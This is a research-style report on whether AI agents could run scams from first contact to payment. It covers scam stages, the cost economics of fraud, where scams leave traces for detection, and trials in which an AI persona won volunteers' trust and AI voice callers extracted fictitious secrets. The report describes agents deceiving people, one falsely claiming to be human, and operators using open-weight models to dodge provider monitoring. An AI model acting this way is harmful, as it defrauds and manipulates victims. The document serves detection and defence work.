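# Autonomous AI agents running scams from first contact to payment, and how they could be detected

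## The stages of a scam and what an agent would have to do

Online scams are frauds in which a stranger uses messages or calls to persuade someone to part with money. Until recently people did all the talking, and the cost of their labour limited how many targets a gang could work on at once. Large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on text to write replies and follow instructions in ordinary language, can now do some of the talking. An LLM becomes an *agent* when a developer connects it to memory and tools so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. In principle, an operator (the person or group that sets up a scam and profits from it) could give an agent a goal and leave it to find victims, talk to them and collect the money. Such a scam would be autonomous *end-to-end*, from first contact to payment.

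Some scams are harder for an agent to run than others. They can last from a few minutes to months, and what they require besides conversation varies just as widely.

### A long scam and a short one

Romance-investment scams take a long time. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) divides them into three stages, the hook, the line and the sinker, and draws on interviews with people who had worked inside such operations.

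The hook stage consists of first contact and filtering. A worker sends opening messages in bulk, often texts that seem meant for someone else or messages from a dating profile. Anyone who replies gets friendly questions about their age, job, city, family and experience with investing. The team drops people who seem to have little money, reply rarely or keep voicing doubts. The worker then coaxes the promising ones from the platform where they met onto an encrypted messaging app.

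During the line stage, which lasts weeks or months, the worker writes to the victim every day as an invented person, usually attractive, self-made and comfortably off. This person remembers what the victim said and shares a made-up past in return. The worker brings up money gradually, as a kind of mentoring. If the victim wants a video call, the worker uses a stand-in or face-swapping software.

In the sinker stage, a senior colleague takes over. The victim opens an account on an investment site that the gang controls, and the site displays false profits. *United States of America against Chen Zhi* (2025), a U.S. Department of Justice indictment of the chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, describes how one network in New York allegedly did this. "Introducers" chatted with victims, while separate "account managers" gave out bank details and doctored the trading profiles. The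 managers paid out small withdrawals to make the investment look sound, but demanded taxes and fees for larger ones. Eventually both the introducers and the managers stopped answering. Prince Group at first rejected the accusations, according to the news site The Record, but it has largely collapsed since Chen's arrest.

The "free item, just pay delivery" scam has almost no line stage. In the version that Squire (2026) simulated in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, with LLMs playing both parties, a seller on a buy-and-sell site offers free patio furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance through a payment app, and never delivers the furniture. In the conversations that ended in payment, the buyer typically paid by the third turn. *Victim as a Service* (2025), a paper about engaging with scammers in order to study them, counts advance-fee and parcel-fee frauds among the "low-interaction" scams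 because they need so little conversation before payment.

A plain chatbot could hold the whole of that short conversation. The harder part is collecting enough fees. Squire set the delivery fee at $70, whereas victims of investment sites tied to a single supplier reported average losses of over $150,000, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*. An operator would need more than 2,000 delivery fees to match the loss of one such victim, and a steady supply of listings and accounts to collect them. Automating the conversation does very little to reduce that work.

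### What a scam needs besides words

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) splits a fraud into six stages: planning, gathering information on targets, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling. The hook, line and sinker stages all fall mostly within engagement. The other five mostly cover what an operator must have or do outside the conversation.

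The hook requires accounts, phone numbers and identities to register them with. Gressel and colleagues heard that identities for profiles cost $70 to $100 each. The indictment alleges that one Prince Group executive helped procure millions of mobile numbers and account passwords in about 2018. It also describes documents about two facilities where 1,250 phones controlled 76,000 accounts on one social media platform, about 60 per phone. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam messages posted on Reddit, describes gangs that rent numbers, use disposable SIM cards and replace both when they are detected.

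The line needs less: photographs, a persona with a consistent history, and someone or something to appear on camera now and then. The sinker needs the most. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a fake investment site, including its source code, cost a little over $200. Keeping such a site online is a separate business. The Treasury sanctioned Funnull, a Philippines-based company it accuses of buying internet addresses in bulk from cloud companies and reselling them to criminals, along with web templates and machine-generated domain names. When a legitimate provider took a site down, the criminals could quickly move it to a new address.

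The scammer then needs somewhere to receive the money. In the New York case, victims wired it to bank accounts in the names of shell companies in Brooklyn and Queens. These were mule accounts, which receive stolen money and pass it on. The indictment alleges that professional launderers, an online gambling business and cryptocurrency mines were behind them. The delivery-fee scam needs only a working payment-app account to receive the money, but it also requires a marketplace listing, a seller's account that moderators don't remove and a way to move the money. Squire's simulation left all of these out, as Squire notes.

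An operator can buy nearly everything on this list and give the agent the passwords, so the term "end-to-end" is ambiguous. One agent might use accounts that a person bought and a website that a person rented, while another might have to register the accounts and put up the site itself. Both could run a conversation from first contact to payment without human help, but the second task is far harder, and success at the first is not evidence that an agent could do it. A scam can still be end-to-end in the sense used here if people launder the money, because laundering happens after payment.

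### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A chatbot produces one reply to each message and does nothing in between. It works from a *system prompt*, the standing instructions someone gives the model before a conversation begins, and whatever part of the conversation still fits in its input. That is enough for a simple scam, such as selling patio furniture that doesn't exist, but keeping up a false friendship for two months requires more software around the model. *Memory* stores what the victim has said and returns it to the model when it is relevant. *Tools* let the model send messages, search the web, fill in forms and make purchases. *Scheduling* starts the model when no message has come in, so that it can say good morning or write again after a silence. *Speech* software turns a caller's voice into text and the model's text into a voice, which lets the agent attempt *vishing*, or fraud by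 voice call.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives much the same description in general terms: a model with memory, a computer interface and a web browser, pursuing goals with much less human oversight. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the loop that connects these parts, in which the agent plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and revises the plan.

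Gressel and colleagues had to build most of these parts for a week-long trial in which volunteers chatted with an LLM they believed to be a person. They explain that an ordinary chatbot would have failed because it answers instantly and never starts a conversation. Their agent had one component for dialogue, one for the style and timing of its messages, one for memory and the day's agenda, and one for judging whether a volunteer who had gone quiet seemed open to hearing more. It took a good deal of engineering even though it covered only the line stage and didn't have to register accounts or collect payment.

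### Assisted, semi-automated and autonomous operation

Operators can use the same model with different degrees of automation. In *assisted* operation, a person sends every message and uses AI to draft, translate or polish it. In *semi-automated* operation, the AI sends some of the messages. In *autonomous* operation, the AI runs a stage without a person approving each message.

These grades describe how people and software work together, not how skilled the software is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement" and treats it as a choice that developers make. In a scam, the user is the scammer, not the victim. A mediocre model that sends out wrong-number texts all night unsupervised therefore has more autonomy than a very capable one that must ask before each action.

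Each stage also gets its own grade, and a single scam can mix all three. Software might send the opening messages by itself, a worker with a translation tool might handle the line, and a human specialist might close. Calling the whole thing "an AI scam" would be accurate but would leave out which stages the software ran by itself.

Most reports of AI in fraud leave it unclear how much of the work was automated. Workers told Gressel and colleagues that they pasted a victim's messages into ChatGPT and copied the answer back, which is assisted operation. Some operations were also piloting a set-up in which one worker used an LLM to answer several victims at once. Whether that counts as semi-automated depends on who pressed send, which is unclear from the description. Automation also doesn't necessarily involve an LLM. The indictment describes the phone farms in the Prince Group documents as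 automated call centres, and the alleged purchase of phone numbers dates from years before ChatGPT.

Official counts are even less detailed. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints "referencing AI" in 2025, out of about a million, according to PPC Land's account of its annual report. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake social profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and bogus videos among the uses the FBI meant. The total could therefore include complaints about both a gang that generated one profile picture and a gang whose agent ran every conversation. It probably also misses some scams that used AI, since victims who never suspected a machine had no reason to mention one. Mai and colleagues add that the available incident reports rarely specify which models the criminals used.

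### Can it, will it, and does anyone do it?

Claims about scam agents tend to merge three questions which call for different evidence.

Whether an agent *can* carry out a stage is a question about capability. Simulations and trials with people can help answer it if someone has built a competent agent and told it to try. Whether a commercial model *will* agree to do it is a question about safeguards, the provider's measures against misuse, which include trained refusals, filters and account bans. Squire's experiment explicitly addressed this second question. It gave ten models an ordinary seller's instructions and recorded what each did with the buyer's money. Only evidence from real operations can show whether criminals *do* use agents this way.

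*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested agentic romance scams in a synthetic online environment. Safety features stopped the most advanced models from running the scams, and very small models could not run them well enough on their own. Moderately sized open-source models did not refuse and were capable enough, at a cost more than 90% below that of human labour. A refusal by a leading commercial model is therefore little evidence of what an operator can obtain, because operators can run open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) on their own machines, where the developer does not see how they are used.

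Even if AI models are able and willing to run scams, that does not show that scammers use them to do so. Gangs that have already paid for a compound full of coerced workers may see no reason to change, and insiders told Gressel and colleagues that such labour was still cheaper than paying for model access. However, KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, a September 2026 news story about a finding by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported fake dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas had interacted with 25,000 people. This is evidence that real scammers use AI on a large scale, but the number of personas does not by itself show whether a person was approving the messages or which stages the AI handled.

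Mai and colleagues asked whether models give useful information to a *human* who is planning a fraud. Their results bear mainly on assisted operation, because a model that is useless as an adviser could still perform well as the seller of patio furniture.

### Where a scam leaves traces

Each thing a scam needs comes from somewhere, and whoever supplies or carries it has a chance to notice. Five places matter most.

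| Observation point | What it can see | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Instructions and replies that pass through its own service, often across many victims | Anything an operator runs on an open-weight model; usually the payment |
| Messaging service or marketplace | New accounts, listings, patterns of contact, user reports, and message text where encryption does not hide it | Whatever happens after the conversation moves to another service |
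| Telephone network | Numbers, SIM cards, the volume and timing of calls and texts | Chats inside internet apps; usually what a caller says |
| Victim's device | The conversation as the victim experiences it, potentially across several apps | The operator's other victims |
| Payment firm | The amount, the recipient and the history of the receiving account | The conversation that led to the payment |

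Operators already exploit the gaps between these places. At the end of the hook, they move the victim to an encrypted app, so the first platform can no longer see the conversation just as the deception gets serious. The handover to a senior colleague at the sinker can also hide the request for money from the model provider, which may see only weeks of friendly chat, as Gressel and colleagues warn. A romance-investment scam gives defenders months of traces to find, though they are spread over several companies. But a delivery-fee scam may involve only one marketplace and one payment app, and the money can be gone after three messages.

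Detecting a scam also differs from detecting an agent. A payment firm can stop a transfer to a mule account without knowing whether a person wrote the messages that led to it. Of the five, only the model provider sees the automation directly, and only for models it hosts. The others have to infer it from the timing, volume or wording of what reaches them.

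## The main views on automation and on where to detect it

People who study scam agents disagree about whether AI agents will replace the workers in scam compounds or remain one of their tools, and about who is best placed to detect them. The two questions are connected because a gang whose workers consult a commercial chatbot leaves different traces from one that runs agents on its own computers.

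### The case that agents will replace the workers

Gressel and colleagues make the fullest case for replacement, based on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had survived trafficking, and 30 were more senior people such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own field contacts, so the sample probably leans towards people who had got out. For safety, the researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews.

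Their central figure comes from one company division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. Trafficking victims sketched its floor plans, and its personnel department confirmed the staffing. About 87% of the staff worked on the hook and the line, the stages that consist of chatting with targets. The other 13% took the money, laundered it, ran the technical systems and managed everyone else. If agents could do all the chatting, the division would need only about 39 people.

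The chatting also looks easy to automate. Workers follow playbooks under strict quotas, and one survivor recalled that "we just had to copy and paste". *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes a trafficked worker in Myanmar who had to meet that deadline with each of his many victims. Of the 145 insiders, 127 told Gressel and colleagues about systematic handovers from one stage to the next, so a gang could replace the workers in the early stages without reorganising the rest.

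The researchers list four incentives to automate scams. Models could take over repetitive, scripted work at lower cost. They could keep up many more conversations at once, and in more languages. A gang without hundreds of workers in one building would have less to fear from police raids. Agents might also be better at winning trust, as the researchers' seven-day trial suggested.

Gangs have at least begun to automate. The interviewers started asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they spoke to from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Some syndicates employ software teams with AI specialists. Gressel and colleagues expect gangs to automate the remaining steps as they see rivals make more money by doing so, as prices fall and as the police close compounds.

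The paper's abstract presents the 87% figure as the share of scam labour in general, but it comes from that one division. Headcount is also a poor measure of difficulty, since the remaining 13% may do the part that agents are worst at. Gressel and colleagues seem undecided about this themselves, since they predict eventual end-to-end automation but also expect people to keep handling the sinker. If they are right about the sinker, automating the rest would create a bottleneck, because ten times as many trusting victims would need ten times as much of the senior staff's attention.

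### The case that AI remains a tool

Some of the best evidence against replacement comes from the same interviews. Gressel and colleagues heard that LLMs were automating the hook, but nobody reported an agent that ran a complete line stage, let alone a complete scam. Insiders named cost as the main obstacle, since trafficked workers were still cheaper. They also agreed that gangs reserved the sinker for senior specialists. That stage is short, but a mistake can waste weeks of work. The specialist has to read the victim's mood and improvise when the victim resists, while someone keeps the fake investment site and the laundering going.

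OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, which covers accounts the company had banned, supports the same view. The groups behind these accounts mostly added AI to their existing methods. Every scam operation that OpenAI had identified and banned that year used its models mainly to save effort or reach more people, typically by translating, writing messages and producing social media posts. One scam centre in Myanmar used them to allocate desks and dormitory places, which suggests that it still had plenty of staff.

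However, OpenAI's sample would not include a gang that had built an agent around an open-weight model. The report is also more than a year old, although later evidence is similar. In *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams*, Schneier (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a Cambodian network in which people were still operating the fake personas with ChatGPT's help.

Trafficking into scam centres also continues. Associated Press' *Criminal gangs luring hundreds of thousands of people to work* (2026) reports a warning from the International Organization for Migration, a UN agency, that gangs have trafficked hundreds of thousands of people into the centres and that the agency's caseload is growing. Many of the victims are educated English speakers, whom gangs would have less reason to hold captive if their AI agents wrote fluent English unaided. But the caseload can also grow because raids free more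 people, so it is a weak guide to how many new workers the gangs want.

### The cost argument at 2026 prices

The insiders' claim that trafficked labour was cheaper dates from 2024 and 2025, and Gressel and colleagues give no figures for either side of the comparison. In Squire's more recent marketplace simulation, 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 in model time, or 1.5 cents each. That covers both the seller and the buyer, so a real scammer would pay less. But the conversations were short, and a romance scam takes weeks.

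The price of a short conversation gives a rough estimate for a whole romance scam. For a separate test of content filters, Gressel and colleagues generated artificial romance dialogues with 30 to 50 turns a day. At 40 turns a day, a two-month romance would take 2,400 turns. If a three-turn conversation costs 1.5 cents, that comes to $12. The true figure would be higher, because the model has to process its notes and the recent messages again before each reply, and an agent with several components calls the model more than once per message. If this makes each turn ten times as expensive, the romance would cost $120.

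A worker in a scam compound handles dozens of conversations at once. Using an AI agent to replace a worker with 30 victims would cost between $180 and $1,800 a month in model usage. The gang has to house, feed and guard a worker, so the agent may well be cheaper at $180, but may not be at $1,800.

If the saving of more than 90% over human labour in *Cheap Date?* is realistic, coerced workers must cost less than a tenth as much as the labour in that comparison to be cheaper than an agent. The insiders' cost argument therefore looks considerably weaker than when they made it, at least for a gang that can build and maintain an agent, though the gang has to pay engineers before it saves anything. The difficulty of automating the sinker is now a better reason to expect AI to remain a tool than the cost of conversation is.

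### What it takes to break even

In a short scam, the model costs so little that the operator can profit at almost any success rate. If a conversation costs the operator *c* and a successful one brings in *v*, the operator breaks even when a fraction *c/v* of conversations end in payment. Squire's seller could offer to take half of the $70 delivery fee in advance, so a successful conversation yields at least $35. If each conversation costs 1.5 cents, the break-even rate is about 1 in 2,300.

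Squire's simulated buyers paid in 61% of conversations. They were LLMs instructed to want the furniture, so that rate is weak evidence of how often people would pay. But even if people paid a hundredth as often, the payments would total about 14 times the model's cost.

Accounts add to the cost of each conversation, because a bought identity costs $70 to $100. If the model costs *c* per conversation, and a profile costs *a* and survives for *n* conversations before the platform removes it, each conversation costs *c + a/n*. A profile that lasts for 100 conversations adds 70 cents to $1 to each of them, roughly 50 to 70 times the cost of the model. It would have to last for about 4,700 conversations at $70, or 6,700 at $100, before the operator had spent as much on the model as on the profile.

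Some accounts are far cheaper. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to pass the text-message check when registering a fake account. The global average was $0.08 for Meta and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The table shows what share of conversations must end in a $35 payment for the operator to break even, for different account prices and lifespans.

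| Price of the account | Lasts 10 conversations | Lasts 100 conversations | Lasts 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 (text-message check, Meta) | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 2,300 |
| $1.02 (text-message check, WhatsApp) | 1 in 300 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 2,200 |
| $70 (bought identity) | 1 in 5 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 410 |
| $100 (bought identity) | 1 in 3.5 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 300 |

An account with a bought identity costs more than the model in every column of the table. An account that passes only a text-message check costs less than the model, unless the platform removes it within about five conversations on a Meta service or 68 on WhatsApp. However, the text-message check yields only an empty profile, and it sometimes fails. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake U.S. Facebook accounts, one big vendor's service worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked more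 than 90%. The table also leaves out the cost of the account that receives the money. Accounts are therefore the main cost when an operator needs them to pass for real people or when platforms remove them quickly.

### Why scammers filter their victims

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, explains why so many scam emails are ridiculous. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but somebody has to correspond with the people who reply, and most of them never pay. If a thousand people reply and one eventually sends money, the other 999 conversations were wasted. A tale of stolen millions in West Africa puts off nearly everyone who would have seen through the scheme later. The few who still answer are unusually credulous, so scammers spend their time on the people most likely to pay.

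Herley treats the scammer's choice as a problem of false positives. A *viable* target would pay, giving the scammer a net gain of *G*. Any other target costs *C* in wasted effort. If a fraction *d* of the population is viable, talking to everyone is profitable only when *d* exceeds *C/(G + C)*. For example, if 1% of people would pay, the net gain from each payer must be more than 99 times the cost of a conversation. This is the same rule as *c/v*, because the payment *v* equals the net gain plus the cost of obtaining it.

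When talking to everyone would lose money, the scammer has to guess who is viable, and wrong guesses wipe out more of the profit as viable people become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost, and the scammer can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time when shown one of each. If one person in ten is viable, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of viable people. If only one in a hundred is, it reaches 34%. A tenfold drop in viable people therefore reduces the number of victims about 24-fold.

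Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. The clichéd ones may come from beginners and mostly fail. This is a fair criticism of Herley's explanation for Nigerian emails, but the broader claim that scammers filter their targets has better support, since compound workers do this during the hook.

When conversations are cheap, scammers have much less reason to filter out sceptical people. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that the labour of persuading people had been the real limit on scams, and that LLMs would remove it. Scammers could then open with a more plausible story and pursue the much larger group of people who would never believe in a Nigerian fortune. In Herley's terms, *C* falls, so people who are much less likely to pay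 become worth pursuing. At 1.5 cents a conversation and $35 a payment, it is worth replying to anyone with a better than 1-in-2,300 chance of paying. An LLM may now keep replying to a suspicious person whom a human worker would have dropped on the first day.

Scammers still have reason to filter out people who are unlikely to pay. Herley guessed that perhaps one person in 10,000, or fewer, would fall for the Nigerian scam. At that rate, with only $35 at stake, even a 1.5-cent conversation is too expensive to have with everyone. Accounts add to the cost. If a $100 profile lasts for only 100 conversations, a target needs a better than 1-in-34 chance of paying to be worth one of them.

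Cheap conversation also weakens a defence Herley suggested, which was to feed scammers plausible targets who never pay. These decoys lower the share of targets who are viable. In one calculation, lowering that share from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million cut the share of the population that lost money by a factor of 3,500. But that result assumes that each wasted conversation is a significant loss to the scammer. A decoy that used up an hour of a worker's day in 2012 might now cost an operator a cent or two, so decoys would be useful mainly for gathering information, such as the number of a mule account.

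### Where detection belongs

Gressel and colleagues focus on model providers, whose safeguards they tested because these companies host the most powerful models and gangs already use them. They propose software that checks whole conversations for signs such as very fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of money, because the individual messages in a romance scam are friendly and look harmless. In August 2025 they sent Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recommendations that included better monitoring for scam patterns.

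The best argument for starting with the provider is that it can act early and on many cases at once. If one agent is courting a hundred people through a hosted model, the provider could in principle link the conversations before anyone has paid. Squire's conclusion that "capability is not the constraint; willingness is" gives another reason to start there, because the provider trains the model and so has the most influence over what it is willing to do.

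Scams are difficult to detect from individual requests to a model. Much of what OpenAI investigates falls into what it calls a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that may be innocent or criminal depending on the context. The company therefore looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each request alone. This monitoring does not cover open-weight models.

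An agent needs a way to reach people whichever model writes its messages, which is the main attraction of looking for it at the services it uses to contact them. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, points out that each fake account starts with a phone number and the SIM hardware behind it, and calls this dependency a "choke point". He was speaking mainly about political manipulation and fake popularity, but the university's account describes the same market in fake accounts as central to online scams.

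Prices in that market vary widely by country. A text-message check cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM prices and photo ID rules. They argue that regulating SIM cards could discourage abuse, and the UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. Higher prices alone would not stop a delivery-fee scam, because one $35 payment would cover seven accounts even at the Japanese price. Operators can also register a Facebook account in a cheap country and use it in an expensive one, which is harder on WhatsApp because other users can see the phone number. Services would also have to remove fake accounts quickly to make them unprofitable.

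Herley's paper contains the strongest argument for detecting scams by monitoring how money moves, although Herley did not make it for that purpose. A scammer who wins someone's trust but cannot move the money irreversibly has only wasted time. "Few programs output cash", as Herley puts it, and emptying bank accounts means recruiting and managing mules. Software has made the conversation cheap but not the movement of money, which every successful scam requires.

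However, stopping payments is less decisive when attempts cost so little. If payment firms blocked nine out of ten of the $35 payments, the break-even rate would rise from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 230, which an operator might still manage. Blocking hurts the operator more if they lose the receiving account each time and have to buy another. Payment firms also have to act after the deception has worked, when the customer wants the transfer to go through.

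These approaches can support one another. OpenAI reports that it and Meta have each shared information about scammers that helped with further investigations and bans. The dispute is mostly about which approach to prioritize.

### The facts on which the views part

Several disagreements would narrow if better evidence settled the following questions:

- **Can an agent keep a stranger's trust for months and then handle the sinker?** If it can, gangs lose their best reason for keeping senior staff in the conversation. If it can manage only the line, the likely result is a smaller compound with people still taking the money.
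- **Is an agent cheaper than a coerced worker once the gang has paid its engineers?** The estimates above leave room for either answer in long romances, and gangs that already have a building full of workers may need a large saving before they change.
- **Do operators mostly use hosted models or open-weight ones?** Providers can do a great deal in the first case. In the second, the work falls to everyone else.
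- **How many conversations does a fake account survive?** The answer determines whether accounts are a serious expense or a trivial one, and so how much messaging services can achieve by removing them faster.
- **How many fraudulent payments can firms stop without blocking honest customers?** The case for relying on payment firms is strong if they can stop nearly all of them, and if each failure also costs the operator a mule account.

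## Do people trust and obey a scam agent?

A gang can use an agent for the long middle stage of a romance scam only if victims come to trust it and do what it asks. Gressel and colleagues tested both trust and compliance over seven days. Most other experiments on people have lasted only minutes, though some had larger samples, stronger human opponents or real money at stake.

### A week of texting

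The researchers recruited 36 volunteers through a university in India and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and ten others withdrew, which left 22 people from 12 countries, most of whom had degrees. The volunteers believed they had joined a study of how people form relationships online. Each agreed to text two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a university staff member, and the other was an agent whose messages came mainly from Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025.

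Both partners worked from a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. They began with small talk, moved on to more personal subjects and kept the conversation friendly, not romantic. On the seventh day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. This request stood in for a scammer sending a victim to a fake investment site.

The volunteers then rated each partner from 1 to 5 on statements about trust. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026), a WIRED article about the trial, reports averages of 3.78 for the agent and 3.31 for the human partners. If people trusted both equally, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007). The agent's lead was clearest on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and on feeling connected (p = 0.020). Reliability, meaning whether the partner would keep a promise,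 presumably also matters to someone about to hand over their savings. The agent scored higher on that too, but chance could more easily explain the gap (p = 0.076).

Volunteers were also more likely to install an app when the agent suggested it (46%) than when a human partner did (18%). One volunteer described the agent's company as "almost addictive".

### How much 22 volunteers can show

Those percentages correspond to roughly 10 and 4 people out of 22. With so few people, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 27% to 65% for the agent and 7% to 39% for the human partners. Because the same people received both requests, the overlap between these intervals does not settle whether the difference is real. The right test would be a paired analysis, which compares each volunteer's two answers.

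Such an analysis counts only the people who complied with one partner and not the other. If ten people complied with the agent and four with the human, six more people must have complied only with the agent than only with the human. The strength of the evidence depends on how many people complied with both. The table shows every possibility, with the p-value from an exact McNemar test, which is how often tossing a fair coin for each person counted would produce a split at least that lopsided.

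| Complied with both | Agent only | Human only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the agent. That is quite possible, since someone willing to install an app for the partner they liked less would probably do it for the other too. But Gressel and colleagues report only the two percentages, so readers can't check their claim that the difference is significant.

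Even a solid difference might not be due to the agent's skill at conversation, because the human partners and the agent made different requests. The human partners recommended a puzzle app. The agent asked volunteers to try a productivity app that its invented persona had supposedly helped to improve, which made the request a favour to a friend. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have made people suspicious. That is a fair point, but they could have swapped the apps for half the volunteers to separate the effect of the app from that of the partner.

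The human partners were also poor substitutes for scam workers. They had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their regular jobs. According to Greenberg's article, the researchers described the human texter as an expert in romance scams, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers, who have months of practice and work under coercion, would probably do better. And if only a few staff members did the texting, one or two dull correspondents could account for much of the gap.

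Some of the extra trust may have come from extra contact. The volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the agent, which could reply at any time of day and restarted the conversation after long silences. But a gang using an agent would have the same advantage, since a human worker with dozens of victims cannot attend to one of them all day.

Availability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 university students exchanged answers to a series of questions with a partner for 15 minutes. The partner's answers had been written in advance, either by other students or by PaLM 2, an older Google model, so neither kind of partner could be quicker or more attentive. When the questions were personal and the students believed their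 partner was human, they felt closer to the partner if the AI had written the answers. The researchers, who had predicted the opposite, attribute this to the AI's answers disclosing more about the invented person's life and feelings. Telling students that their partner was an AI reduced the closeness they felt but didn't eliminate it.

The trust result therefore has some independent support, at least for the early part of an acquaintance. The 46% compliance rate is a much less reliable guide to how many people would obey a scammer. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, which implied that the university vouched for their safety, and the volunteers were required to stay in contact with them. The rate also leaves out the nearly one third of enrollees who dropped out, mostly for lack of time or interest, whom a scammer would have to count as failures. The app was also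 free. On the other hand, compliance might be higher in a real scam, because the volunteers were probably more digitally literate than the average victim and a real scammer would have months instead of a week.

Gressel and colleagues say that the compliance rate does not predict financial losses, and no scam operator took part in the trial. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper that models how AI manipulates fraud victims, nonetheless cites the rates of 46% for AI and 18% for humans as direct evidence that AI "already outperforms human operators" at extracting compliance.

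### Doubts during the week and afterwards

Some volunteers briefly doubted that the agent was a person, usually because it seemed to know so much. It also made mistakes, such as forgetting a name or introducing itself twice, but people accepted the excuses a forgetful friend might give. One volunteer asked whether the agent was using AI to write its answers, and believed its claim that it was typing between work projects. According to Greenberg, only one of the 22 volunteers concluded unaided that their partner was a chatbot.

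When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, and 20 or more only about once in 16,500 trials. The volunteers must have noticed real differences during the week but had no reason to think they mattered. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome reinterpret oddities they had explained away, but that bias alone cannot explain how so many picked the right partner.

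Unlike victims, they could also compare the agent with a person they had been texting at the same time. Someone with a single online admirer has to judge that correspondent against a general idea of how people write. Still, the result suggests that people miss agents partly because they never seriously consider that they might be talking to one, and a well-timed warning might change that.

### Agents on the telephone

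A fraudulent phone call can be over in two minutes, so researchers can test one from start to finish. For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built a voice agent called ViKing and had it phone 240 people recruited online. Each participant played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls in random order. Two callers made ordinary enquiries. The other tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or social security number, all fictitious.

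Of the 240 participants, 124 gave the information away. The rate depended heavily on what the researchers told them beforehand. Of the 60 who received no warning, 46 (77%) disclosed it. Of the 60 who were told that scammers had already targeted the company by phone and that staff must protect its information, 20 (33%) did. The researchers ran these groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

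Of the 116 people who did not give the right information, 48 offered to transfer the call or asked for the request by email, and the agent then hung up. They protected the information without confronting the caller, and they didn't need to know that it was a machine or a criminal.

Recognising that the caller was a machine did little to protect people. After the researchers revealed that the callers were automated, 82% of the 240 participants, or about 197 people, said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. Since 124 participants had disclosed the information, at least 81 must have both disclosed it and said they had recognised the machine. Some may have overstated how early they noticed. But many legitimate businesses use automated callers, and a person can recognise a voice as artificial and still believe the call comes from the IT department.

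The role-play probably raised the disclosure rate, because participants were supposed to be helpful and the secrets weren't their own. It also makes it hard to generalize the effect of the warnings to real life, where nobody warns people just before the call. At the prices of the time, a fraudulent call cost $0.39 on average, and the synthetic voice made up 72% of that. The cost per success ranged from $0.50 to $1.16, depending on how strongly the researchers had warned people.

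*DEF CON's 'vishing' competition shows off social engineering tricks* (McKay, 2024) describes a contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, in which contestants phone real companies and try to learn details such as which antivirus software they use. The employees who answer don't know they are being tested. Contestants may not ask for passwords or personal data, and they may not frighten anyone.

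In August 2024, voice agents competed against the two experienced social engineers who run the contest. Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, reports that the agents obtained 17 pieces of information in 22 minutes and the humans 12. The humans still won by 1,500 points to 1,450, because a good cover story got them the more valuable items early. Carpenter helped develop the agents and works for a company that sells security training. The human opponents were far stronger than the university staff in the seven-day trial, so a near draw is impressive. But each side had only one session, and who happened to answer the phone could have decided the result.

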